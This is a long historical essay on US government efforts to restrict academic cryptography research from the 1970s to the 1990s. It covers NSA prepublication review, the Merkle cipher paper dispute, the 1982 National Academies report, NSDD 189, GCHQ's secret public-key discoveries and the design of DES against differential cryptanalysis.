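The procedure was supposed to be a two-year trial, but the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in effect. It reported that the NSA had made only a few requests for changes and that the procedure appeared to have had no long-term chilling effect on academic research. It is unclear when the practice ended or whether anyone formally ended it.

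If the NSA objected to about 7 percent of papers and made only "a few" requests, the total number of papers cannot have been very large, since even 200 would have produced 14 objections. The review probably survived partly because it placed few demands on anyone.

The finding that research had not suffered lasting harm also calls for some caution, because the council did not study the question itself. It cited a 1994 report for the Association for Computing Machinery. Landau, the report's lead author, had written a decade earlier that it was too soon to tell, so she had at least been willing to wait for evidence.

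Davida thought the NSA had done harm, and told Markoff that it had "bullied the academic community". He had warned in 1981 that restraints would seriously affect the quality of research, but in the same interview with Markoff he called the United States the leading country in cryptographic research. He complained that this research had not led to products. That complaint may well have been justified, but the voluntary review of papers is an unlikely cause of the lack of products, since the government had much stronger controls over the export of cipher equipment.

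### The "blockbuster" paper

The NSA was not entirely satisfied with the scheme either. According to Wallerstein, it worried about the precedent, presumably because agreeing to voluntary review might make it hard to get compulsory powers later. It also saw a danger in letting authors send papers to a journal and to the agency at the same time.

The agency's biggest fear was a "blockbuster", a single paper reporting a radical breakthrough that might get through the review and do serious damage. It thought this would become much more likely as commercial interest brought more researchers into the field.

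If that is the main danger, it is not very reassuring that 44 of the first 46 papers were harmless, because a review can work well for years and then fail on the one paper that matters. The fear was plausible, since the field had recently produced two such breakthroughs within about six months. Diffie and Hellman published their paper in November 1976, and the inventors of RSA announced their method in April 1977.

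A voluntary system is also weakest with a breakthrough paper like that. Most researchers would not mind changing a paragraph in a minor paper, but one who withheld a breakthrough would be giving up the best work of a career, and might get nothing in return if another group published the same result a month later. The NSA could ask the researcher to wait, but it had no power to hold the paper during a dispute.

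MIT routinely sent its papers to the NSA and to outside experts at the same time, so the agency might have little time to act. By the time an NSA mathematician had read a paper and decided that it was dangerous, the outside experts best able to understand it could have read it too. The agency could still ask for changes to the published version, but the information would already be in circulation.

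Early copies of MIT's papers were still useful to the NSA. If a paper exposed a weakness in an American cipher, the agency would have time to start fixing the cipher before the journal came out. This helped protect American messages even if the author refused to change the paper. It did much less to stop foreign governments from learning that their own ciphers were weak, because the agency could not prevent them from reading the journal.

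### Ralph Merkle's cipher paper, 1989

Ralph Merkle was one of the two students who stood on stage at Cornell in 1977 while Hellman presented their work. By 1989 he worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, and had written the paper "A Software Encryption Function".

IBM had designed the Data Encryption Standard to run fast on special hardware, which most computers did not have, and it was slow as ordinary software. Merkle estimated that a cipher designed for software could be five to ten times faster and equally secure. His paper described two such ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, along with Snefru, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file so that a user can check whether anyone has altered it.

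Khufu splits each block of a message into a left half and a right half. It then scrambles them repeatedly, using tables of random-looking numbers that it generates from the user's key. With very short binary numbers, one round works like this:

1. The left half is 0110 and the right half is 1011. The secret table has four entries: 1001 at position 00, 0011 at position 01, 1100 at position 10 and 0110 at position 11.
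2. The last two digits of the left half are 10, so the cipher looks up the entry at position 10, which is 1100.
3. It compares that entry with the right half, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. Comparing 1100 with 1011 gives 0111.
4. It rotates the left half by two places, which turns 0110 into 1001 and moves fresh digits into position for a later lookup.
5. It swaps the halves. The new left half is 0111 and the new right half is 1001.

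Anyone who has the table can reverse these steps. The real cipher uses 32-bit halves and 256-entry tables, and it switches to a new table after every eight rounds. Merkle expected most users to run it for 16 to 32 rounds.

The core of the cipher takes only about ten lines of code. Customs officers can stop shipments of cipher machines, but any competent programmer with Merkle's paper could implement his cipher on an office computer. The paper also discussed the design of the lookup tables in the Data Encryption Standard. According to Markoff, the NSA had restricted publication on that subject. Merkle argued that designers should publish their criteria for such tables so that users need not worry about a hidden weakness.

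In late June 1989 John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, repeated a rumour that Merkle's Snefru had approval for use in the United States and that Xerox wanted people to use it widely (Gilmore 1989, *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*). About two weeks later Merkle telephoned Gilmore and said that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal.

People disagreed about why Xerox had decided not to publish the paper. The story in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989) was that a division of Xerox sold a lot to the NSA, and the agency had threatened to take its business elsewhere if the company published. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, told Markoff that it was a business decision and had "nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure". But Xerox executives also said the NSA had reviewed the paper and told the company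 it would prefer that the paper not be published. The NSA said it had no record of any review.

Xerox had shown the paper to government officials while seeking a licence to export a computer program, so the paper might never have entered the voluntary scheme. That may explain the missing record. Gilmore's and Spencer's explanations also differ less than they seem to, because a company that drops a paper to keep a large customer happy is making a business decision and also doing what the customer wants.

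By then it was too late to keep the paper private. Gilmore wrote that Xerox had distributed it without conditions for several months before the NSA heard of it. Merkle had also given it to several colleagues for comment. One of them, unhappy that the NSA had restricted its circulation, passed a copy to Gilmore.

On 13 July Gilmore announced on Usenet, a network of electronic discussion groups, that he had published the paper and would send a copy to anyone who paid him $10. He argued that offering the paper for sale made it legal to export, because ITAR exempted information that was already published and generally available. About twenty minutes later he posted the full text, which went to more than 8,000 sites around the world.

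Merkle sent the sites a short letter saying that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Gilmore had already written that Merkle had not asked him to do it and should not be blamed. According to Markoff, Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox said it would not sue. Five days after Markoff's article appeared, Cunningham posted the paper to Usenet again in *the recent uproar* (1989).

The case is an imperfect test of the 1981 procedure, because the review seems to have come through an export application and Xerox had a customer to protect. It does show that the NSA could influence researchers whose employers had something to lose. Merkle worked for Xerox, and the agency apparently kept the paper out of a journal just by stating a preference. A tenured professor with no government contracts would have been freer to refuse.

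The NSA had no such hold over Gilmore, who pointed out that he did not sell it anything. The paper could stay private only if everyone who had received a copy over those months went along with the agency's wishes. One reader who objected and another who was willing to post the paper were enough to send it around the world.

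## The 1982 National Academies report and the 1985 rule on unclassified research

Bobby Inman left the NSA in 1981 to become deputy director of the CIA. On 7 January 1982 he told the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers in many other fields should accept prepublication review similar to what cryptographers had just agreed to.

The Reagan administration was alarmed by how much American technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. Officials thought the American lead in some military technologies was shrinking, and that the Soviets could not have narrowed it without Western help. Much of the technology, such as microchips and lasers, also had civilian uses, so companies and universities were developing it outside the government's secrecy system. Cryptography had already presented the same problem on a small scale.

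### Inman's warning to scientists

In *Classifying Science*, a version of his argument printed in *Aviation Week*, Inman (1982) named computer hardware and software, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures as fields where publication could do harm. He suggested that peer review should consider potential harm to the nation, both before research started and before publication. The cryptographers had agreed only to the review of finished papers. He also wanted quick appeals, and compensation where appropriate.

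Inman pointed out that academics who took money from companies routinely accepted limits on publication to protect trade secrets, and asked why national security should count for less. But a professor who dislikes a company's terms can turn down its money, while Inman's system would have covered whole fields.

He also answered the complaint that the government had never made its case. He wrote that the reasons for keeping something secret were often more sensitive than the information itself, and that congressional committees could examine them in private. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason for scientists to accept Inman's estimate of the danger.

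William Carey, the association's executive officer, replied that this was open-ended censorship without precedent in peacetime. He imagined CIA staff searching research proposals for key words. Inman's article did not say who would do the reviewing, so Carey was partly answering press accounts of the plan. He claimed that scientists knew better than the CIA when their ideas touched on national security. In cryptography they often could not know, which is why Hellman had asked the NSA what to avoid. Carey was more persuasive in saying that the government should argue before Congress for any special powers it wanted over cryptography, instead of asking for review across all of science.

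In March Inman repeated the warning to two House subcommittees. Hilts reports in *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology* that Inman said he was trying to "goad" scientists into acting before the government did, and that restrictions might come within 18 months. But he conceded that scientific papers were only a "very small part of the problem". He worried that the Soviets would turn to universities as the government closed off their other sources.

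### The San Diego optics meeting

In August 1982, hours before the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers opened its annual symposium in San Diego, the Commerce Department warned the organisers by telegram that some presentations might break its export rules. Scientists from 30 countries were attending, including four from the Soviet Union.

Defense Department officials then called speakers one by one into a hotel room, according to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*. They asked whether the department had sponsored the work and whether the speaker had clearance for the paper. One engineer said nobody had asked for a withdrawal, but thinking about the penalties under export law was frightening enough.

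Early press reports said about 100 papers were withdrawn. The National Academies later reported that it was more than 150 out of 626.

Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, lost two papers on atmospheric physics. He told Ackland and Atlas (*U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, 1982) that everything in the papers came from the open literature or his own experiment. Stephen Bryen of the Defense Department told Ackland and Atlas that officials had averted "a significant security disaster".

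Some of the papers had plausible military uses. One concerned small flexible mirrors that might help a laser send messages by satellite to submerged submarines. But in February 1983, Corson reported in *What price security?* that many of the papers now seemed likely to be cleared and published in the proceedings. Soviet scientists could then read them at home, so the government would only have delayed their access to those papers.

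The government had a stronger claim to review these papers than most cryptography research, because nearly all the authors worked for it or had Defense Department funding. A department spokesman complained that many had submitted their papers only two or three weeks before the meeting. Even so, warning authors about export law at the last minute was a poor way to enforce a contract.

Officials were also inconsistent about what they restricted. About four months before a meeting in New Orleans the following February, an Army scientist submitted a paper on using optical fibres in missiles. The Army called the subject sensitive, he withdrew, and the session collapsed. In the exhibition hall nearby, Hughes Aircraft displayed a fibre-guided system that could be used in an anti-tank missile, and the Army command that had objected to the paper did not complain about the display.

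### What the Soviet Union gained from open research

Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the National Academies panel that examined the wider dispute. Its 19 members included six current or former university presidents, four technology executives and a former director of the NSA. Unlike the members of the Public Cryptography Study Group, the panel's members obtained security clearances. All of them received secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, and six had access to material at the highest levels.

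The National Academies panel published its unanimous conclusions in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It agreed with the administration that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But in the serious cases it examined, the agencies showed it no documented loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication.

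The serious losses mostly involved equipment. The Soviet bloc had bought or stolen hundreds of machines for making microchips, including furnaces, crystal pullers and mask aligners. Intelligence officials told the panel that together, these machines could meet all Soviet military needs for microelectronics.

Officials estimated that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. Only "a small percentage" came from communications involving scientists and students.

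The National Academies noted that both figures came from Senate testimony Inman gave in May 1982. He had no obvious reason to understate the danger from universities, which makes his "small percentage" more believable. But the 70 percent figure describes who collected the technology, not how they got it. Intelligence officers used open methods as well as secret ones, and the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to sort through unclassified material from around the world. Some of that 70 percent could therefore have come from publications.

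The lack of documented harm is better evidence, though it has limits too. The government committee responsible for studying the losses was given that task only in late 1981. To prove that a paper had helped the Soviet military, an analyst would have to trace it from an American laboratory to a particular weapon. A stolen furnace is much easier to notice than an article read in a library. The panel admitted that people could interpret its negative finding in different ways.

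The panel did have reasons to expect the harm to be small. Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and secrecy within the Soviet system made it hard for civilian scientists to pass ideas to them. Like the Commerce Department's 1980 study, the panel thought papers rarely pass on manufacturing know-how. People usually learn that by working alongside experts for a long time, so the panel worried more about long research visits than about journals.

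In a 1987 study, the National Academies listed espionage, illegal diversion of goods and legal sales as the main channels of technology transfer, and again did not include open publication.

The panel was studying only how American technology strengthened the Soviet military, so its findings do not contradict Inman's earlier claim that publications on codes had caused the NSA to lose vital information.

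### The panel's four conditions

The panel recommended that the government place no restrictions of any kind on access to university research or communication about it, whether the work was basic or applied, unless the technology involved met all four of these conditions:

1. The technology is "developing rapidly", and it takes only a short time to get from basic science to an application.
2. The technology has "identifiable direct military applications", or it has both civilian and military uses and involves "process or production-related techniques".
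3. Transferring the technology would give the Soviet Union "a significant near-term military advantage". (In its executive summary the panel wrote "benefit" instead of "advantage", which would be slightly easier to show.)
4. The United States is the only source of information about the technology, or any friendly countries that could also supply it have controls as secure as the American ones.

The panel gave two examples of research that should stay open. Work on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins used in medicine, was moving quickly but did not seem to lead to any significant military advance. The science of aircraft design plainly mattered to the military but was changing too slowly to give the Soviets much of an advantage soon. Part of microelectronics was the clearest example of a field that might meet all four conditions.

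The panel did not apply its test to cryptography. Public-key methods would have met the first two conditions fairly easily, since engineers could use them quickly and armies need codes. The fourth condition would have been harder to meet, because a mathematician in any country could work on the subject without special equipment. The third counted only gains to the Soviet Union, so it left out much of what the NSA feared. A paper that helped several smaller countries protect their messages could have failed the panel's test for restriction and still done the agency serious harm.

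If government-funded research met all four conditions and would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time, the panel thought the government should consider classifying it. For the few remaining "gray areas", it wanted limits written into the research contract in advance, and it opposed using ITAR or the Commerce Department's export rules. The contract could go no further than two restrictions:

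- It could bar citizens of named countries from working directly on the project, but not from entering university buildings or taking courses.
- It could require researchers to send certain manuscripts to the funding agency when they sent them to a publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

This resembled both the cryptographers' voluntary review and the 60-day clause in Leonard Adleman's NSF grant, except that Adleman could not publish during the government's review. Corson acknowledged that even under the panel's version the government would have strong bargaining power, because it could still classify the work or cancel the contract.

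He also saw two problems with setting the rules in advance. Nobody can be sure what research will find, as the NSA had discovered when it reviewed the proposal that led to RSA, and officials might protect themselves by adding restrictions a project did not need. The panel wanted the government to keep a regular count of its restrictions, which would at least have shown how often officials did this.

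### Why the cryptography scheme was hard to copy

Inman had presented the cryptographers' review as an example for other fields, but the panel concluded that it was "unlikely to be applicable" to them. It left open the possibility of using the scheme elsewhere if the right conditions existed. Wallerstein, in his staff paper for the panel, explained what was unusual about cryptography:

- Only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, and most of them were colleagues.
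- They published fewer than 100 papers a year.
- The NSA had the technical skill to judge the papers and used cryptography directly in its own work.
- Few papers caused a problem for the agency.

These conditions made the review easy to run and fairly tolerable for authors. A small staff could read everything, and authors could expect the readers to understand the mathematics. Most authors also had little to lose by taking part, because the agency would probably not object.

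The San Diego symposium shows how much other fields differed from cryptography. It alone had more than six times as many papers as cryptographers published in a year. No single agency had expertise across optics comparable to the NSA's in cryptography, and responsibility for export controls was scattered. Physics Today counted 44 activities to study or carry out the controls, in about ten departments and agencies.

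Wallerstein's list explains why the scheme was easy to run, but it doesn't show whether the scheme prevented any harm. The panel may also have heard a favourable account of the scheme. Corson wrote that everyone the panel consulted was satisfied, though he knew some researchers had refused to cooperate. The panel's published list of briefers includes Hellman and Rivest but not Davida, who had written the dissent.

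### National Security Decision Directive 189

The panel's advice did not change the government's behaviour quickly. In early 1983 a White House working group wrote seven drafts of a policy on export controls and scientific research, failed to agree on any, and disbanded. Organisers closed several technical meetings and courses to foreigners over the next two years. In April 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 papers at another meeting of the same optics society. The Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark* reported that the Pentagon blocked some completely and allowed others only if foreign citizens stayed out. The researchers had accepted prepublication review as a condition of their Defense Department grants.

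That September, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which covered federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the policy was that such research should remain unrestricted, and that the government should use classification in the rare cases where it needs to restrict it.

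As written, the 1985 rule was more permissive than the panel's plan, because it left no gray area between open and classified research. An official worried about a project had to either use the classification system or leave the results unrestricted. Classifying research was also difficult, because most universities refused to do classified work on campus. The government would often have had to move the project elsewhere or continue it without the same researchers.

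But the directive exempted restrictions set by statute, so export controls remained, and the State Department could still restrict encryption software in the 1990s. The directive also did not cover private companies' own product research, so Ralph Merkle's employer could still keep his cipher paper out of a journal in 1989.

The Congressional Research Service described the directive as current federal policy in December 2004. No president appears to have revoked it since, so it is probably still in effect in 2026. A president could replace it without Congress's approval.

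Both sets of export rules also came to exclude fundamental research. But according to the Congressional Research Service, a project loses that exclusion if its results go through prepublication review for sensitive information. A university that agreed to the kind of review the Corson panel had recommended could therefore need an export licence before a foreign student could join the project. This gave universities a reason to refuse such reviews even when they did not expect the government to object.

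## What open publication cost the NSA and what it gave

The NSA failed to stop most of the papers it worried about, so we can compare its predictions with what happened. It had expected foreign governments to adopt better ciphers, find flaws in the ones they already used, and perhaps learn how to attack American messages.

### The agency's own account of the damage

In the late 1990s Thomas Johnson wrote a Top Secret history for the NSA, which the agency later released with many passages removed. He had interviewed Inman, and because he was writing for colleagues with clearances, he had little reason to hide bad news. Johnson says the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". But in the released text on that dispute, he never names a country whose messages the NSA could no longer read because of an academic paper.

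The one measurement he reports is from 1979, when Inman asked a panel of outside experts to assess the codebreaking of G Group, the division whose targets included the Third World. The panel concluded that it was "at an all-time peak". By then Diffie and Hellman's paper had been out for about three years and RSA for two. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but governments rarely replace their cipher machines that quickly. The panel also warned that public cryptography was already producing technology that only specialists used to have.

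G Group had the most to lose from better foreign ciphers, yet it wanted the NSA to do nothing about academic research. Its staff thought any public discussion would make other governments more aware of weak codes and lead them to buy better machines. If they were right, Meyer's letter and the 1978 secrecy orders may have done some of the damage the agency feared by putting cryptography in the newspapers.

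The NSA's most specific prediction of harm was its 1980 warning, reported by the National Academies, about Adleman's and Rivest's proposed research. The NSF funded both men anyway, and no public evidence confirms that publishing their results did serious harm. Boak's lectures for the NSA give another reason to be cautious about claims of harm. He said in 1981 that officials who wanted secrecy were "quite capable of asserting irreparable harm where little or none exists", and cited secrecy orders on trivial patents.

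Bomgardner, writing after the NSA chose Diffie for its Hall of Honor in 2020, concluded that "the cryptologic world did not end" and that the agency had continued to do its job. An article honouring Diffie was unlikely to accuse him of doing terrible damage, but the NSA was also unlikely to honour him if it thought he had.

None of this shows how much intelligence the NSA lost. Measuring the loss would require a list of the messages the agency could no longer read and the reason for each loss, which it keeps secret. Boak explained why when he discussed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the civilian cipher of 1977. He said the NSA was not breaking it. When asked whether it could, he said he did not know and would not say if he did. A "no" would reveal an upper limit on the agency's abilities, and a "yes" would reveal a lower limit.

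Johnson's NSA history gives a good example of the problem. In 1976 another panel told the agency that it was close to a codebreaking success comparable to those of the Second World War, and the NSA built a huge project on that expectation. A senior official later said "the operation was successful, but the patient died". The released text does not explain what went wrong. Nothing in it suggests that academic research was a cause, but an outsider cannot rule that out.

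Even the NSA may not know how much publication harmed it. If a foreign ministry bought a better cipher machine in 1985, it might have done so because its officials had read about public-key cryptography or because a Swiss salesman had persuaded them.

### A supply of ciphers without much demand

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs in 2014 that people had adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. As a result, less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected, and the consequences for national security were less dramatic than he had feared.

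Inman's statement is stronger evidence than a similar one from an old opponent would be, because he had seen the secret evidence and was admitting that his own forecast had been too pessimistic. But he left the NSA in 1981 and was speaking more than thirty years later about matters he still could not fully discuss.

Boak saw the same thing at the time. Four years after the government adopted DES, he told newcomers that there had been "no rush to acquire equipments in quantity". Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the loss may also have been smaller than expected because people who do use strong ciphers often choose bad keys or make other mistakes. An intelligence agency can then read their messages without breaking the cipher.

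One objection is that the government itself was holding down demand. A reader called "paul", commenting on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014), thought Inman was being slightly disingenuous. Export controls forced companies to maintain one version of a product with strong encryption for Americans and another without it for everyone else. This raised the price of the encrypted version. It also made that version less useful, because encryption only works if both parties have it.

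Boak's NSA lectures partly support the objection, since export controls were one reason he worried less about companies than about academics. But he also thought customers worried less about eavesdroppers than the NSA had expected, and that the government had been slow to publish supporting standards. The export controls were also not fully effective. According to Johnson, a study in March 1994 counted 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries, although this does not show how many people used them.

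Export controls and lack of interest probably both limited the harm from the papers. The controls restricted the products that compancould build from them. The more that restriction mattered, the weaker the experience is as evidence about what happens when both ideas and products spread freely. Demand came later, once web browsers and messaging apps began to encrypt automatically, so Inman's verdict fits the 1980s better than the present.

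### What the British had already discovered

Cryptographers at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had secretly found public-key methods before Diffie and Hellman. One of them, James Ellis, later wrote an account of the discovery for CESG, GCHQ's communications security arm. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage the vast number of keys they needed. In January 1970 Ellis showed that public-key cryptography was possible in theory, but he had no practical method.

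His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes it in about a page. The method is essentially RSA. The receiver multiplies two secret primes and sends the product to anyone who wants to write to them. The sender then raises the message to a power, which is the product itself in Cocks's method and a separately chosen number in RSA.

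The product of the primes 3 and 11 is 33. A sender with the message 4 raises it to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver's private number is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10, which is one less than 11. The receiver raises 31 to the 7th power and divides by 11, which leaves a remainder of 4. A similar step with the other prime leaves 1. The only number below 33 that leaves 4 when divided by 11 and 1 when divided by 3 is 4, the original message. The RSA example with the same primes, message and private number also produced 31.

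In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, described a method that relied on the discrete logarithm problem, as Diffie and Hellman's later did. He wrote in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that it was secure only if nobody found a good way to solve the interceptor's problem. Schneier reported in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed GCHQ's claims. Inman has claimed that the NSA had public-key cryptography about ten years before Diffie and Hellman, but he offered no evidence.

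The table compares the secret discoveries with the open ones, including an attack on ciphers that IBM kept quiet.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | About 6½ years |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| A method based on discrete logarithms | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Under 3 years |
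| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Academics, 1990 | About 16 years |

The public-key discoveries stayed secret for only a few years, even though very few people outside government were working on codes. Ralph Merkle had also begun working on how to agree on a secret key in public before he joined Hellman's group, so silencing Diffie and Hellman might not have delayed the idea for long. Inman's first plan was a law letting a new board restrict sensitive research for up to five years. Five years would have been long enough to matter, but researchers abroad could have published the same results in the meantime.

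These gaps may make secrecy look less effective than it is. Outsiders know about these cases because someone rediscovered the results and the agencies or companies eventually admitted having them. If GCHQ or the NSA made a discovery in 1974 that nobody else has found, the table would not include it.

People who hold a secret can also misjudge how close others are to it. In June 1976, Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea of public-key cryptography but did not yet know how to make it work. In July, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that they had little idea how to do so. According to Bomgardner, they found a way a month later. By October, an NSA official had written a memo titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

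The agencies made little use of their head start. In 1981 Boak still doubted that public-key cryptography had much of a future. He complained that it needed very long keys, that one garbled digit could ruin a whole message, and that an impostor could supply a false key. These problems were real, and the first two made the method awkward for long messages. But outside researchers found ways to deal with them, partly by using public-key cryptography only to exchange the key for an ordinary cipher. Boak had noticed that it might suit such short messages. The NSA later used RSA to exchange keys in the STU-III, its secure telephone.

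The British kept their discovery secret long after secrecy could have protected anything. In 1994 an NSA newsletter called it a "poorly kept secret" that was still classified. GCHQ acknowledged it in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

### DES and the attack that IBM kept quiet

DES grew out of work on cash machines. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM about protecting the messages that instructed the machines to dispense money. Two years later the National Bureau of Standards, which set computer standards for the federal government, asked companies to propose a cipher. The NSA gave Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, a security clearance so that he could work with the agency.

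Johnson confirms Kahn's suspicion that the NSA was divided over whether to get involved. A good encryption standard might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered how much the Soviet Union was learning from American telephone calls, which was a strong argument for helping Americans protect themselves. Some staff also hoped that one dominant cipher would drive out competitors and leave the NSA with fewer ciphers to worry about.

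The NSA tried to get both security and access. It helped IBM strengthen DES against every attack except brute force, trying every possible key. It also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a brute-force search was 256 times easier at 56 bits than at 64, and would have been another 256 times easier at 48.

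DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and runs 16 rounds. In each round it mixes one half with bits from the key, looks up the result in eight fixed tables called S-boxes, and uses the output to change the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four.

IBM's designers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers like this. They called it the T attack, and academics later named it differential cryptanalysis. An attacker who tries to follow one message through DES soon gets lost, because unknown key digits affect every lookup. The trick is to follow the difference between two messages instead. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained the method after having helped to design the cipher. With very short numbers, it works like this:

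1. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two chosen messages. Part of one is 0110 and the same part of the other is 0011, so they differ in the second and fourth places.
2. The cipher mixes in the secret key by flipping a message digit wherever the key has a 1. If the key digits are 1010, the two parts become 1100 and 1001. They still differ in the second and fourth places. Any other key would also leave the difference unchanged, because it would flip the same places in both messages.
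3. An S-box then changes the difference, but some results are more likely than others. When two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs. Eight of those pairs produce outputs that differ by 0010. The attacker can therefore guess that output difference with a one in four chance of being right, without knowing the key.
4. The attacker chains such guesses together through the rounds. If the final encrypted messages differ as predicted, the guesses were probably right, and the attacker can start to work out digits of the key.

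IBM defended against this by making every chain of guesses long and unlikely to succeed. It chose S-boxes for which no guess had more than a one in four chance of being right, and it arranged the cipher so that a chain had to pass through many of them. Ten guesses at one in four would all succeed only about once in a million attempts. Shamir and another Israeli researcher, Eli Biham, later estimated that an attacker would need about 160 trillion chosen messages to break DES this way. The attack was impractical because the target machine would have to encrypt all of them.

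The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talking to the NSA, IBM's team decided that explaining the S-boxes would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

Outsiders found the attack in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas to break a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir began their work that year. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in another attack on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon after.

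Secrecy thus gave the United States about 16 years in which foreign designers could unknowingly leave their ciphers open to differential cryptanalysis. The value of that advantage is hard to estimate. The attack normally requires the attacker to choose what the target encrypts, which someone intercepting an embassy's radio messages usually cannot do. Attacking a weak cipher takes far fewer chosen messages, though, and the NSA may have had other ways to use the idea.

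The secrecy also left friendly designers uninformed, including the NTT engineers who designed FEAL. Businesses that relied on FEAL were using a cipher that others could break. American companies designing their own ciphers could have made the same mistake as NTT.

The NSA's greatest loss was trust. Academics suspected that it had hidden a "trap door" in DES so that it could read messages without the key. A Senate inquiry cleared the agency, but the suspicion continued because IBM would not explain the design of the S-boxes, which in fact made DES stronger. The critics had a much better case about the short key. In 1979 Inman called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it, but Johnson's history shows that the agency had pushed for a shorter key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found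 a DES key in under three days.

Outside researchers could not tell whether an NSA secret protected users or exposed them. This mattered again in the 2000s, when the NSA promoted an American algorithm that was insecure against the agency's own interceptors, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure*. People who had distrusted DES for the wrong reason were still right to worry about what the agency might do.

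### An NSA employee at a cryptography conference

Some evidence that open research did little harm comes from *Cryptolog 126* (1994), an issue of NSA's internal newsletter. In it, an employee who heard 34 papers at Eurocrypt '92, an academic conference in Hungary, reported "almost nothing at Eurocrypt to interest us (this is good news!)". The employee called three of the last four sessions "of no value whatever" and reported no new ciphers and no new attacks on old ones.

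These remarks are useful because the employee was writing for colleagues and had no reason to reassure the public. But they are weak evidence. In *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?*, Aaronson warns that this was one opinionated person, probably bored and trying to amuse colleagues. Several leading researchers, including Shamir and Rivest, did not attend. Aaronson adds that the theoretical work the employee mocked had already transformed the field and later won three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. That work could still have been irrelevant to the NSA.

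A bigger problem is that the employee seems to have missed the importance of a talk by Mitsuru Matsui and a colleague at Mitsubishi, who had found a new attack on FEAL. The employee noted that it had "become popular to pick on FEAL" and that this attack needed less material than earlier ones. A year later Matsui applied the same approach to DES, and in 1994 he used it to recover a DES key. His method, linear cryptanalysis, can work with messages the attacker knows but did not choose. It still needed an enormous number of them, but it was a serious new attack on the most widely used cipher in the world.

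The employee also doubted that a new attack on part of MD5, a fingerprinting method like Merkle's Snefru, would prompt a revision. Researchers broke the full method in 2004. An attendee who thought a talk harmless may not have seen where the research would lead.

### What public testing gave in return

The same conference shows how public testing made ciphers better. Claus Schnorr, a German mathematician, had proposed a fingerprinting method the year before, and two groups had found the same flaw in it. At Eurocrypt he presented a repaired version, which another researcher soon broke. The NSA's employee joked that being attacked was a good way to get more publications. Before any bank had spent money on the method, the attacks also showed that nobody should use it.

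Public testing also improved the government's standards. Arjen Lenstra, a number theorist at the research company Bellcore, found that some choices of numbers in the proposed US standard for electronic signatures would make it unexpectedly weak. At Eurocrypt, he recommended using 1,024-bit numbers instead of 512-bit ones, and the official from the standards agency agreed. The panel thought the flaw was too subtle to be deliberate. One of its members said people challenged DES and the signature standard so much because they did not trust the US government, so the earlier secrecy had at least led them to look carefully.

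Businesses also learned from open research when their keys were getting too short. In 1977 researchers could factor numbers of about 38 to 45 digits, and by 1992 they had reached 115 to 129. RSA is safe only if its numbers are well beyond that limit. A bank could not have learned this from the NSA, because the agency would not reveal how well it could factor. Researchers could not prove that a cipher was safe, but one that had survived years of public attack was a safer choice than one nobody had been allowed to examine.

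Commerce gained a great deal. By the early 1990s DES was the most widely used cipher in the world, and banks had invested so much in it that in 1987 they asked the NSA not to replace it yet. RSA and the Diffie-Hellman method later let people shop and bank online without first receiving a key by courier. GCHQ's discoveries could not have done this while they were secret.

The military gained too. Boak admitted in 1981 that most military and nearly all civilian government telephone and radio conversations were still unprotected. The NSA's equipment was expensive and took years to produce. He reported that some of his colleagues thought cheap commercial devices could fill the gap and that even a weaker cipher would be better than none, but others were not persuaded.

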